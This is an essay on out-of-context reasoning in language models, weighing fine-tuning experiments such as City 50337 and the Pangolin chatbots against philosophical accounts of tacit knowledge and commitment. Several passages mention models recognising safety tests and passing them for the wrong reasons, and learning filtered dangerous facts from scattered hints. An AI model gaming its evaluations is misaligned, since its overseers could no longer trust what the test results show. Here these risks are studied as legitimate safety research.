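# Out-of-context reasoning as evidence that training gives language models more than a vocabulary

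## What out-of-context reasoning is

A language model does out-of-context reasoning when it reaches a conclusion that requires inference, but neither the premises nor the steps of the inference appear in its context. For example, in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on documents that gave only distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337". When asked which city this was, the model could answer Paris, although no training document stated that fact and the question included no distances.

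The practical interest comes from AI safety. A developer might delete every document that states a dangerous fact, such as one about a pathogen, and still leave hints scattered through the remaining text. If a model can put the hints together during training, it can still learn the fact, and nobody reading the documents one by one would notice.

### Training, context and written reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation from the input text to the probabilities is called a forward pass.

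The weights take shape mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous corpus of web pages, books and articles and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) briefly describes the procedure. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model given a question may continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text.

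Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of documents. To make an assistant, companies fine-tune a model on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, using the same next-word training as in pretraining. They commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards answers people prefer.

Most of the evidence on out-of-context reasoning comes from experiments that fine-tune a model on invented documents. Researchers cannot read a whole pretraining corpus, and pretraining a large model from scratch for one experiment would cost far too much. But they can write thousands of documents about a city or company that does not exist, fine-tune a model on them, and know exactly what those documents contain. These experiments are somewhat artificial, since a small, uniform set of documents differs a good deal from the mixed text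 of pretraining, and a model might learn more or less easily from pretraining text.

A trained model can draw on information in its weights and in its context window. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces an answer, including the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. If a user includes a few worked examples in the prompt, the model can continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

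Models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Each token they write joins the context window, so later forward passes can build on the results of earlier ones, and a person can read the steps. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning don't allow chain of thought, because the written steps would put the reasoning in the context.

### The same answer with and without visible steps

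*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by a researcher who has co-written much of this work, illustrates the difference between in-context and out-of-context reasoning with a trivia question that asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that may write freely will reason in context, noting that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize, and then give his name. If the user tells the model to answer immediately and it still produces "Camilo José Cela", the year 1989 appears nowhere in the text. Evans presumes that the model then combined the two facts inside its forward pass.

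Evans counts reasoning as out-of-context when it is non-trivial, leads to a conclusion, and is absent from the context window, whether it took place in the forward pass or earlier, during training. This definition is broad enough that his own list of examples includes a sum such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), answered with no working. There the premises are all in the prompt and only the steps are missing. From a correct answer we learn how much calculation fits into a forward pass, but very little about what the model learned from any particular training document. To study that, we need the narrower sense, in which the premises are missing from the context as well. The Taylor Swift question meets it because neither her birth year nor the list of laureates is in the prompt.

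### Deductive and inductive kinds

In the deductive kind, a model combines facts that appear separately in its training data. The Taylor Swift case is an example of two-hop reasoning, where the model goes from the singer to a year and then from the year to a laureate. Researchers can also test two-hop reasoning with invented facts. For instance, they can fine-tune a model on the statements that a company makes a certain chatbot and that the chatbot answers in German, then check whether the model replies in German when the prompt mentions only the company.

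In the inductive kind, no document states the fact at all, and the model has to infer it from many observations that the fact explains. City 50337 belongs here. Such a fact is latent: the documents imply it jointly and none contains it. Treutlein and colleagues define a test of this ability formally. Let z be the latent information, here the identity of the city. One generating function, φ_T, produces the training documents D from z, and another, φ_E, produces the test questions Q from the same z. The set-up tests inductive out-of-context reasoning if three conditions hold:

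- A model can do well on Q only by learning z from D.
- The questions in Q differ in form from the documents in D and also call on skills or knowledge from pretraining. (Distances go in; a question about the local food comes out.)
- No document from D is in the context window when the model answers.

The first condition is the hardest to establish. A model asked to define an unknown function will sometimes guess a common one, such as x + 14, regardless of its training, so an experimenter has to show that the model gives the right answer more often than it would by guessing.

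The two kinds probably also differ in when the inference happens. According to Evans, the inference for two-hop questions happens in the forward pass, as the model answers. In some inductive cases, he thinks part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. In the distances example, storing thousands of separate figures would take a lot of capacity, but the model can predict them all from the single fact that the place is Paris and the geography it already learned in pretraining.

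Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence that supports the same conclusion. They put up to 200 of their training documents directly into the context window of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked the same test questions without chain of thought. The model did worse than after fine-tuning on all five tasks, and essentially failed on three. If it could not work out the latent fact from observations in its context window, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have worked it out by recalling memorised observations in one forward pass. The comparison was uneven, though, because fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers did not try to optimise the in-context version. The stronger GPT-4 also did better at the in-context version in preliminary trials. The evidence therefore makes inference during training the more likely explanation but does not settle the question.

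*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a further kind, abduction, in which a model uses facts from earlier training documents to infer what best explains some observations. It distinguishes this from the inductive kind, in which a model infers common patterns from observations in the training data.

### Where the term comes from

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger introduced the phrase "out-of-context" to the field in a 2023 workshop paper, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*. They chose it as a counterpart to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had made famous. They studied how a model learns from its training documents, and in particular whether it learns more from text that is, or looks, broadly useful.

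In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on definitions that tied a meaningless string to a famous person, such as "Define xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about xyz in separate documents. The questions don't reveal who xyz is, so a model that uses the definition must get it from elsewhere in its training. The researchers replaced "Define" with random tags, using one for definitions that agreed with the answers and another for definitions that did not. After this training, the models took up new definitions more readily when they carried the tag that had marked definitions consistent with the answers.

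The paper informally defines "internalizing" a statement as treating it as true when answering related questions, which takes more than repeating it. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would suggest Rome to someone who asked how to get to the tower.

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues borrowed the term "out-of-context reasoning" and, by Evans's account, were the first to define it, in *Taken out of context* (2023). They wanted an early sign of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is being tested or in use. They worried that a model could meet a safety test for the first time, recall papers about that test from its training data, and pass for the wrong reasons. Their definition concerns a prompt x and a training document d that are related in a way only a sophisticated understanding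 of both would reveal. A model M does "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if d influences its output M(x), meaning that M would not have given the same output had it never trained on d or on another document with the same information.

They do not rigorously define "sophisticated", but appeal to the kind of understanding that human experts have and that simple numerical representations of word meaning do not fully capture. They also concede that nearly all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree, because it relies on information outside the prompt.

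The three accounts emphasize different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues focus on what a model takes as true from its documents, Berglund and colleagues on a document's influence on an answer, and Evans on the absence of visible steps. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) attributes a looser definition to Berglund and colleagues, in which a model recalls specific facts from training that the context does not contain. By that definition, a model that names the capital of France would qualify, even though it inferred nothing. Evans acknowledges that other definitions exist and offers his as the basic idea. These differences matter when weighing results, because a study of recall may carry the same label as a study of inference but be much weaker evidence.

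### Reasoning or memory

Berglund and colleagues describe three models that give an identical reply in German for different reasons. The first has an instruction to do so in its prompt. The second has memorised a training example that matches the prompt exactly. The third has to connect the prompt to a document that shares no keywords with it. We can't tell from the reply alone which of these happened.

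Evans says that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model has reasoned or memorised its response. Researchers look for questions whose answers a model is very unlikely to have memorised, and he thinks the Taylor Swift question is probably one. It may not be, because a page about the events of 1989 could mention both the singer and the laureate, and a model that had learned that association would need no intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, identifies this as one of two shortcuts. The other is guessing whichever answer is most frequent in general. To rule out the first, the paper drops test questions in which the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training. That requires a fair idea of what the training text contained, and few developers of leading models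 publish theirs.

Invented facts offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot have memorised the combined answer if the facts exist only in separate documents written by the experimenters. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran this test on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other from pretraining. This is a positive result, though a narrower one than the Taylor Swift example might suggest.

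Later models are better at combining facts they already know. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that earlier successes were limited once memorisation and shortcuts were excluded. He wrote new, unusual questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, but still did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so the ability does not simply rise with each release. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported a large gain for that model over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra still did badly on some of the selected problems. The copy of that post on the forum LessWrong omits the worked answers so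 that future models will not train on them.

Even when a model can't have memorized an answer, it is unclear what the model has learned. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a fixed rule that maps each context to probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the rule and is not guaranteed to be logically consistent. Højer assumes this view to draw out its consequences and does not test it experimentally. The view fits a model that stores the identity of City 50337 in one place and uses it for every question about the country, the food and the distance to Sydney, but it also fits a model with a separate habit of wording for each question. It therefore leaves open whether results like the Paris answer show that training leaves structure in a model or only richer habits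 of wording.

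## What it would mean to have more than the vocabulary

A model's answers about City 50337 could come from one stored link to Paris or from many separate habits. To tell which, we need to know how far a model could get on words alone and what else it might have. Philosophers argued over a version of the second question in the 1970s and 1980s, when they asked whether people who speak grammatically have the rules of grammar in their heads.

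### Four grades of surface vocabulary

A model has only surface vocabulary if all it has learned is which words go with which, including paraphrases. This definition covers abilities of very different strength. Suppose a training document states that City 50337 is about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo, and a test question is about what people in City 50337 like to eat. The document and the question share no wording except the city's label.

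The weakest grade is a memorised string. The model can complete the sentence about Tokyo when it sees the opening words but can do nothing else with it, so it will do no better on the food question than it did before fine-tuning.

The next grade is word association. The model has learned that "City 50337" tends to appear near "kilometres" and the names of cities, so those words become more likely whenever the label comes up. This doesn't directly help the model answer questions about food, but an indirect association might help a little. If the documents mentioned Brussels and Geneva far more often than Tokyo, the model could link the label to those cities, and so to European cooking. It would then do better than chance without having worked out which city it was. An experimenter can guard against this by using only distances to faraway cities, or by offering a choice of answers that are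 all European.

A stronger grade is association that holds across paraphrases. The model treats different wordings of a statement alike, so it can say how far a plane would fly from Tokyo to City 50337 even if no document mentions a plane. A test that only rewords the training documents can't distinguish this from real understanding. But the model can only restate what the documents contain, so it can't answer questions about the city's food, which none of them mention.

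In the strongest grade, the model attaches a new name to an old concept. It has learned to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris, so everything it learned about Paris in pretraining is available under the new name. It will get the food question right, along with questions about the river and the language. Success on a test with no shared wording is therefore evidence for this grade over the three weaker ones.

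It is debatable whether a new name for an old concept is still just vocabulary. Someone who learns that Lutetia was the Roman name for Paris has learned one word, and she can immediately say which river runs through Lutetia because she already knows a good deal about Paris. In the same way, a model that learns a new name and answers well must already have something beyond vocabulary, even if the latest training supplied very little of it. If a model can only attach new names to old concepts, it should fail when it has no old concept to use. Balesni, Korbak and Evans's models failed to combine two invented facts, which roughly fits this prediction.

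### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that look quite different but count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys' speech, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and the guided person must know the rule and be able to state it.

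By that standard, no grammar guides native English speakers, who mostly can't state the rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers thought there was a middle possibility, in which native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes Robert Matthews, who calls a position of this kind the "Received View".

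Quine was sceptical of the claim that one grammar implicitly guides a speaker when another fits equally well. He pointed out that English speakers obey every correct grammar in the same weak sense that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. He thought anyone making the stronger claim should be able to point to a difference in what the speaker is disposed to do. Judgements about which sentences are well formed can't reveal that difference, since both grammars allow the same sentences. Quine suggested that a speaker's willingness to make some transformations or inferences, and not others, might reveal it.

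Quine also considered asking the speakers. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that if we don't yet know what would make one division the real one, we don't understand our own question, and the speakers' answers won't help.

An implicit commitment would have to lie in the middle ground that Quine distrusted. The statement "City 50337 is Paris" may fit a model's answers simply because it summarises them well. For the statement to guide the answers, some state of the model that corresponds to it must cause them. Quine's demand for evidence carries over too. If a single stored link and a set of separate habits would produce the same answers on a test, the test gives us no reason to prefer either. (A similar difficulty arises for the training data, because many different rules can fit the same examples.)

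### Beliefs that combine with anything

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described a difference in inference of the sort Quine had in mind. He wanted to separate beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from experiments by E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Something in them had registered the size of her pupils. If one of these men believed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph, he would still be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were enlarged. A man who believed that both her pupils and her earlobes were larger could easily draw that conclusion.

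According to Stich, beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", which means that almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can help someone infer almost any other. His example is a rule of grammar, r, stored in a speaker's language system. Suppose the speaker comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken if she also believes r, perhaps after studying linguistics. She won't if r is merely stored in the system that processes her speech, because the stored rule affects only a narrow range of beliefs about sentences.

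We can adapt this test to a language model. We tell the model that parcels to France need a blue label and parcels to Spain need a red one, then ask it, without letting it write out any working, what colour label a parcel to City 50337 needs. The colours are arbitrary and the rule is new, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. To get it right reliably, it has to combine this rule with what it learned about the city.

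Stich concedes that people miss some inferences open to them and draw others that are invalid. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further and argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than we might suppose and non-verbal states more sophisticated, so both pass tests such as Stich's imperfectly. If that is correct, a few missed inferences would not show that a model lacks a commitment. Asking how widely a state combines with other information is more useful than looking for a pass mark.

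Stich's other feature, the ability to report a belief, is best tested separately, because a model might act on a fact in many tasks and still be unable to state it when asked.

### One state behind many answers

The philosopher Gareth Evans (not the Evans of the primer on out-of-context reasoning) published an influential account of tacit knowledge in 1981. Wright (1986) describes and criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

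Gareth Evans considered a rat that avoids a poisonous food after being sickened by it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but it would show this belief only by avoiding the food. A person with the same belief can keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance, depending on what she wants and what else she believes. Evans concluded that saying the rat has a belief adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and it now avoids the food.

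He thought that an ordinary speaker's grasp of the rules of meaning resembled the rat's state more than the person's, because speakers use it only to work out what sentences mean. He called it tacit knowledge and explained it with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates. Any name can join any predicate, which gives 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. A second theory has 21 axioms, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for joining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences.

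Gareth Evans defines a speaker as tacitly knowing that the name *a* refers to John if, on hearing *a* joined to any predicate they tacitly understand, they are disposed to judge the sentence true if and only if the predicate applies to John. For example, if the predicate applies to bald things, they will judge the sentence true if and only if John is bald. His definition for predicates is the same, with the roles of name and predicate swapped.

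These dispositions alone can't help us choose between the theories, because they concern judgements about whole sentences, which both theories describe. So he added a causal requirement. If the longer theory is true of a speaker, 100 separate states underlie her understanding, whereas if the shorter one is true, there are 20, one for each word. In that case, two states contribute to her response to any sentence, and each state contributes to her responses to ten sentences.

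Two kinds of evidence would favour the shorter theory:

- **Learning.** Speakers who have heard *a* and a predicate in other sentences understand the two together the first time they meet them.
- **Loss.** When illness or forgetting robs a speaker of one sentence, she tends to lose the others that contain the same name or predicate as well.

Researchers can fine-tune a language model on some questions about a city and test whether it then answers others correctly. They can also disable or alter part of the network and check whether the answers about the city change together. If the answers do change together, that is evidence that the model relies on a shared state rather than a separate habit for each question.

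Gareth Evans expected a good account of the brain to settle such cases. Wright disagreed, because he thought evidence from learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we should accept. Wright's point seems right for neural networks too. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity inside a model still has to show what the pattern does before saying what it represents.

Wright also objected that evidence of a shared cause doesn't force us to adopt the theory with 21 axioms. We could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single physical state is involved in understanding all the sentences that contain *a*. That would describe the causes correctly without treating the state as knowledge that *a* refers to John. Similarly, even if one internal state contributes to all the answers about City 50337, we need a further reason to say that the state carries the fact that the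 city is Paris. The best reason would be that when the questions and the surrounding information change, the state's effects change as we would expect if it carried that fact.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans set a higher standard for what counts as a thought, which he called the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that Paris is rainy must also be able to think that Paris is expensive, that Tokyo is rainy, and so on for the other properties and things she can think about. The constraint concerns which thoughts a person can have, whereas Stich's test concerns what she can infer from them. By this standard, a model that could say whether City 50337 was rainy, but could do nothing with the label in a question about the city's age, would not have a thought about the city. Philosophers disagree about how much generality to require. *The generality of particular thought*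 objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and argues for a weaker one.

### What a speaker is bound to accept

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom says that people take on a "commitment" when they make a claim. Someone who asserts that the city is Paris becomes answerable for what follows from that claim. She is committed to the city being in France, even if she never thought about France, and other people may ask for her reasons or point out that she has contradicted herself. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom connects commitments to action, since beliefs, which he also calls doxastic commitments, supply the premises when people reason about what to do.

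This sense of commitment is normative, because it concerns what a speaker ought to accept, given what she has said. In the psychological sense, a commitment is a state that makes someone accept and do things. A careless speaker may be normatively committed to a consequence that she never draws, even though nothing in her mind leads her to it. Conversely, someone may act for years on an assumption she has never asserted and would reject if she heard it.

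Even the normative sense is disputed. *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (2009) argues that Brandom is wrong to treat commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts that his notion of commitment is normative.

Experiments on language models measure the psychological sense. If a model writes that City 50337 is Paris and then that City 50337 is in Spain, we can say that the second sentence is inconsistent with the first. We could say the same of a program that printed memorised sentences at random, so being able to apply this standard to a model gives us no evidence about its internal states. We also can't use a test score to determine whether a model can owe anyone reasons, as a human speaker can, because that depends on the model's place in a social practice.

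An implicit commitment, then, is a psychological state that leads a model to accept and act on a claim's consequences across different tasks, though nobody puts the commitment into words in training. "Accept and act on" excludes a state like the rat's, which affects only one kind of behavior. "Consequences" excludes repetition and paraphrase. We still need logic and ordinary knowledge to work out what follows from a claim before we can check whether a model acts accordingly. A model can meet this definition without being responsible for anything.

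### A chess program and two imagined models

An example from Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981) shows how strict the definition is. The designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for, in effect, wanting to get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained no instruction or statement about getting the queen out early, and the tendency emerged from calculations about other things.

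Dennett used the case to question the idea that every belief must correspond to a sentence stored somewhere. He has a good point, and the definition of implicit commitment doesn't require such a sentence. But the chess program, at least as described, doesn't meet that definition. Its tendency appears in only one task, choosing moves, and for all we know it results from many small calculations that share no common state. In Quine's terms, the designer's remark fits the play, but we have no evidence that anything corresponding to the remark guides the play. The evidence for an implicit commitment would be stronger if the program also advised beginners and commented on other people's games, and if a single adjustment removed its preference for early queen moves from all three activities.

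Not everyone would accept this verdict. Dennett's general view is that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well, as the designer's remark does. The disagreement is partly about what the attribution is for. An opponent trying to beat the program at chess needs only the prediction, but someone who wants to know how the program would behave after a change to its code needs to know what produces the tendency.

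Suppose two language models give identical answers about City 50337. One has a single link from the label to what it knows about Paris, and the other has a huge table with a separate entry for each question. If they agree only on the questions in a particular test, new questions may produce different answers. Adding premises, such as the rule about parcel labels, is especially useful because questions and premises can be combined in so many ways that the table would soon lack an entry for one of them.

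Even if the table is complete and the two models agree on every possible question, they can still differ in how they respond to being changed. Redirecting the first model's link from Paris to Lyon would change its answers about the river, the food and the distance to Tokyo together, whereas changing one entry in the second model would leave all the others as they were. By the definition, the first model has an implicit commitment and the second does not, because no single state in the second leads to the various consequences. This distinction matters in practice to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact, since a single change could remove it from the first model but would barely affect the second. A philosopher who cares only about behaviour may still find the distinction arbitrary.

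Real networks probably fall somewhere between these extremes, with some answers depending on a shared state and others on separate associations.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from out-of-context reasoning to implicit commitment runs as follows:

1. After training, models pass tests that depend on a fact or rule that no training document states.
2. Word association does not predict this success.
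3. So training left a state in the model that carries the fact or rule.
4. That state works as a commitment does, leading the model to accept and act on consequences across different tasks.

If all four hold, the model is implicitly committed to the fact or rule.

The first premise is easiest to check when the model has been fine-tuned on invented documents. In the deductive experiments, it applies only to the consequence the model has to reach, because the documents state the starting facts.

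The second premise holds for memorised strings and for plain association, provided the experimenters have accounted for indirect links such as the one through Brussels. It also holds for association that persists when the wording changes, as long as passing the test requires more than rewording. But if "word association" includes attaching a new name to an old concept, the premise is false, because we would expect a model that had done this to pass.

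The third step is an inference to the best explanation. A table of separate habits could produce the same answers, but we would still need to explain how the model learned those habits. If the fine-tuning documents contained only distances, they gave the model no examples from which to form a habit about food. The training history therefore makes the table much less plausible than it would be if we knew only the answers. It doesn't rule out a mixture, in which a few associations produce many of the answers. Wright's objection also still applies, since a common cause may not be a state that carries the fact.

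The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third. A state could carry a fact but affect only one kind of answer, as a stored rule of grammar does in Stich's example. To support the fourth claim, researchers need to test the model on different kinds of tasks, including some in which it has to act on the fact without any mention of it. They also need to know whether the state persists when someone challenges it, which is part of how researchers measure belief depth.

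The word "training" in the third step is also ambiguous, since it could mean pretraining, fine-tuning or both. In the case of City 50337, fine-tuning may have only linked the new label to knowledge the model already had. That would still support the claim that training as a whole gives a model more than vocabulary, but it would be much weaker support for the claim that a few thousand documents can create a new commitment. To establish the second claim, researchers would have to find something in the fine-tuned model, beyond a new name, that the pretrained model lacked.

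## Acting on stated facts and drawing their consequences

The simplest test of whether a model can use a fact is to state the fact in training but never show the behaviour it describes. Suppose the training documents state that a certain chatbot answers in German but contain no German replies. If the model then replies in German when it plays that chatbot, it has acted on the description.

### Seven fictitious chatbots

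Berglund and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are now several generations old. They invented seven chatbots, each with a simple task. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, after checking by hand that no description included an example of the task. Then they gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the task, and counted how often it responded as that chatbot would. Before fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2% on 100 questions per chatbot.

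The researchers first wrote one sentence about each chatbot and fine-tuned the model on 300 copies of it. The model scored at most 6%, and they attributed the difference from 2% to noise in the automatic grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, some quite loose, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After fine-tuning on these paraphrases, the model scored 17%.

The researchers also added three more chatbots to the training data, with both descriptions and examples of their replies, so that the model might learn that descriptions predict behaviour. The examples helped only when the training data also contained paraphrases.

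The failure with plain copies counts against the simplest word-association explanation. Every copy puts "Pangolin" close to "German", so 300 copies should link the two words firmly. If that link were enough, the model would have replied in German. It didn't, probably because it had just memorised a string.

But we can't conclude that the paraphrases made the model understand the fact, because they also link the chatbot's name to more words, in more kinds of sentence, and sometimes put the task before the name. These extra associations might account for some of the gain. A person who understands "Pangolin answers in German" needs to hear it only once to play the part. Still, pretraining text usually states a well-known fact in many wordings, so the need for paraphrases may matter less there than in a small experiment.

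### Which tasks the models could do

The scores on individual tasks are more informative than the average. These are for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, trained with paraphrases and the extra examples and tested with one particular prompt:

| Chatbot | Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
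| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in the input | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's description contains the sentence it has to say, so a model can pass by associating the name with those words. Without Quokka, the smallest model averages about 2% and the largest 25%, so word association could explain nearly all of the smallest model's success in this test. A reader made a similar point in an online discussion of the paper. One of the researchers replied that the second-smallest model had still beaten the smallest on a different set of tasks that did not include Quokka's. He took this as a sign that small models can do a little more than the simplest association.

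The larger model's antonyms and calling codes are harder to explain by association alone, because the fine-tuning documents contained no examples of either. The model had to connect a chatbot's name to a skill it already had from pretraining, in effect attaching a new name to an old concept. In a later extension of the experiments, GPT-3 models did worse when the chatbots had unfamiliar tasks, as we would expect if the models relied on old concepts.

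The same person noticed that the original grading accepted replies such as "The calling code is +61", which name the task before giving the answer. Writing "calling code" first helps the model find the number. Accepting only bare answers cut accuracy from 34% to 17%, but adding some examples of bare answers to the prompt roughly restored it.

Berglund and colleagues also found that even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked in new words, but were much worse at doing what the descriptions said. This is partly because small models are bad at these tasks even with the instructions in the prompt.

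### From the company to the chatbot

In the harder two-hop version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and the fact that the company Latent had released Pangolin appeared in separate training documents. The best model averaged 9% across the seven tasks.

But GPT-3 models did answer most of the test questions in German with one prompt format. The researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. The argument is sound as long as the models rarely answered in German when the prompt referred to the makers of other chatbots, since fine-tuning on so many sentences about German could make German replies more common in general. The result is also unstable, as the table above shows the same family of models scoring zero on German in the easier test with a different prompt.

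A further experiment shows how a weak tendency can matter. The researchers took LLaMA-7B, a model that had answered in German only 9% of the time in the easier test, and trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a reply *y* was:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

Here sentiment(y) lies between 0 and 1, and is_german(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A control model that had not been trained earlier on the descriptions of Pangolin never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The model trained on those descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

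Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. The descriptions presumably made the model try German now and then, and rewarding those replies made them more frequent. A stated fact can therefore have large effects later even if a direct test barely detects it.

### Playing a character

Another objection in the online discussion was that these experiments measure how well a model learns about a character and imitates it, not whether the model believes it is the character or applies the facts to any concept of itself. One of the researchers agreed, saying they had meant to test out-of-context reasoning, not situational awareness. He said that using several chatbots with different identities would have made no sense if they had wanted to know whether the model had a sense of itself.

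The objection weakens the argument for implicit commitment less, because that argument concerns the fact that Pangolin answers in German. A model can be committed to that fact without taking itself to be Pangolin, just as an actor can know how Hamlet behaves without thinking that he is Hamlet. But playing a part is only one kind of task, and the case for commitment would be stronger if the same model also recommended Pangolin to someone who wanted to practise German, or warned a user who could read only French.

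### When examples point the other way

In the chatbot experiments, no examples competed with the descriptions. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, deliberately made the two conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on dialogues in which an assistant helped with broken objects but refused to give advice about body parts. They also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about particular body parts, which the dialogues never mentioned. For each of these body parts, they measured

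s × [log(p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry)) − log(p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry))]

where D is a model trained only on the dialogues, M is a model that also saw the statements, and *s* is +1 if the statement favours advice and −1 if it favours refusal. A positive value means that the statement moved the model in the stated direction.

The average was 0.58 (95% confidence interval ±0.36), which is a small effect. The paper compares it to a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of answering "Sure", but by the formula, a shift of 0.58 would raise 1% to only about 1.8%.

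A second experiment replaced the dialogues with short profiles of teachers, in which most teachers from European countries were men and most from African countries were women, or the reverse. Separate statements described an exception, such as a European country where nearly all teachers are women. These statements also shifted the models' predictions, with an effect of 1.46 on the same scale for Llama-2 7B. That effect fell to 1.06 when the statements used words such as "women" in place of "female", and to 0.35 when the test prompt named a country's capital instead of the country. The effect grew little with model size. In the GPT-3 family, it rose from 0.31 for a model with 0.4 billion weights to 0.52 for one with 175 billion.

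Meinke and Evans conclude that keyword matching cannot explain the results. That seems right, but a looser kind of association might explain them. A model already links Rome with Italy and "women" with "female", so a boost to one could spread weakly to the other. The effect shrinks when the wording changes, which is roughly what we would expect from such spreading, although a model that made a shaky inference might show the same drop.

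### Working back from behaviour to name

*Out-of-Context Abduction*, from August 2025, tested whether a model that has read about a chatbot can recognise it from its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. They kept Pangolin, changed Albatross so that it gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of one chatbot's replies into the conversation and asked the model to name that chatbot and describe how it behaved.

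After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. But GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time even without seeing any replies, so only the rise above that is evidence of inference. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

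In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models over seven rounds to behave like Axolotl, using replies in which more and more words began with vowels. GPT-4o learned faster if it had first been trained on the descriptions. Half the words in its replies began with vowels after four rounds, while a GPT-4o model without the descriptions took seven rounds to reach that level.

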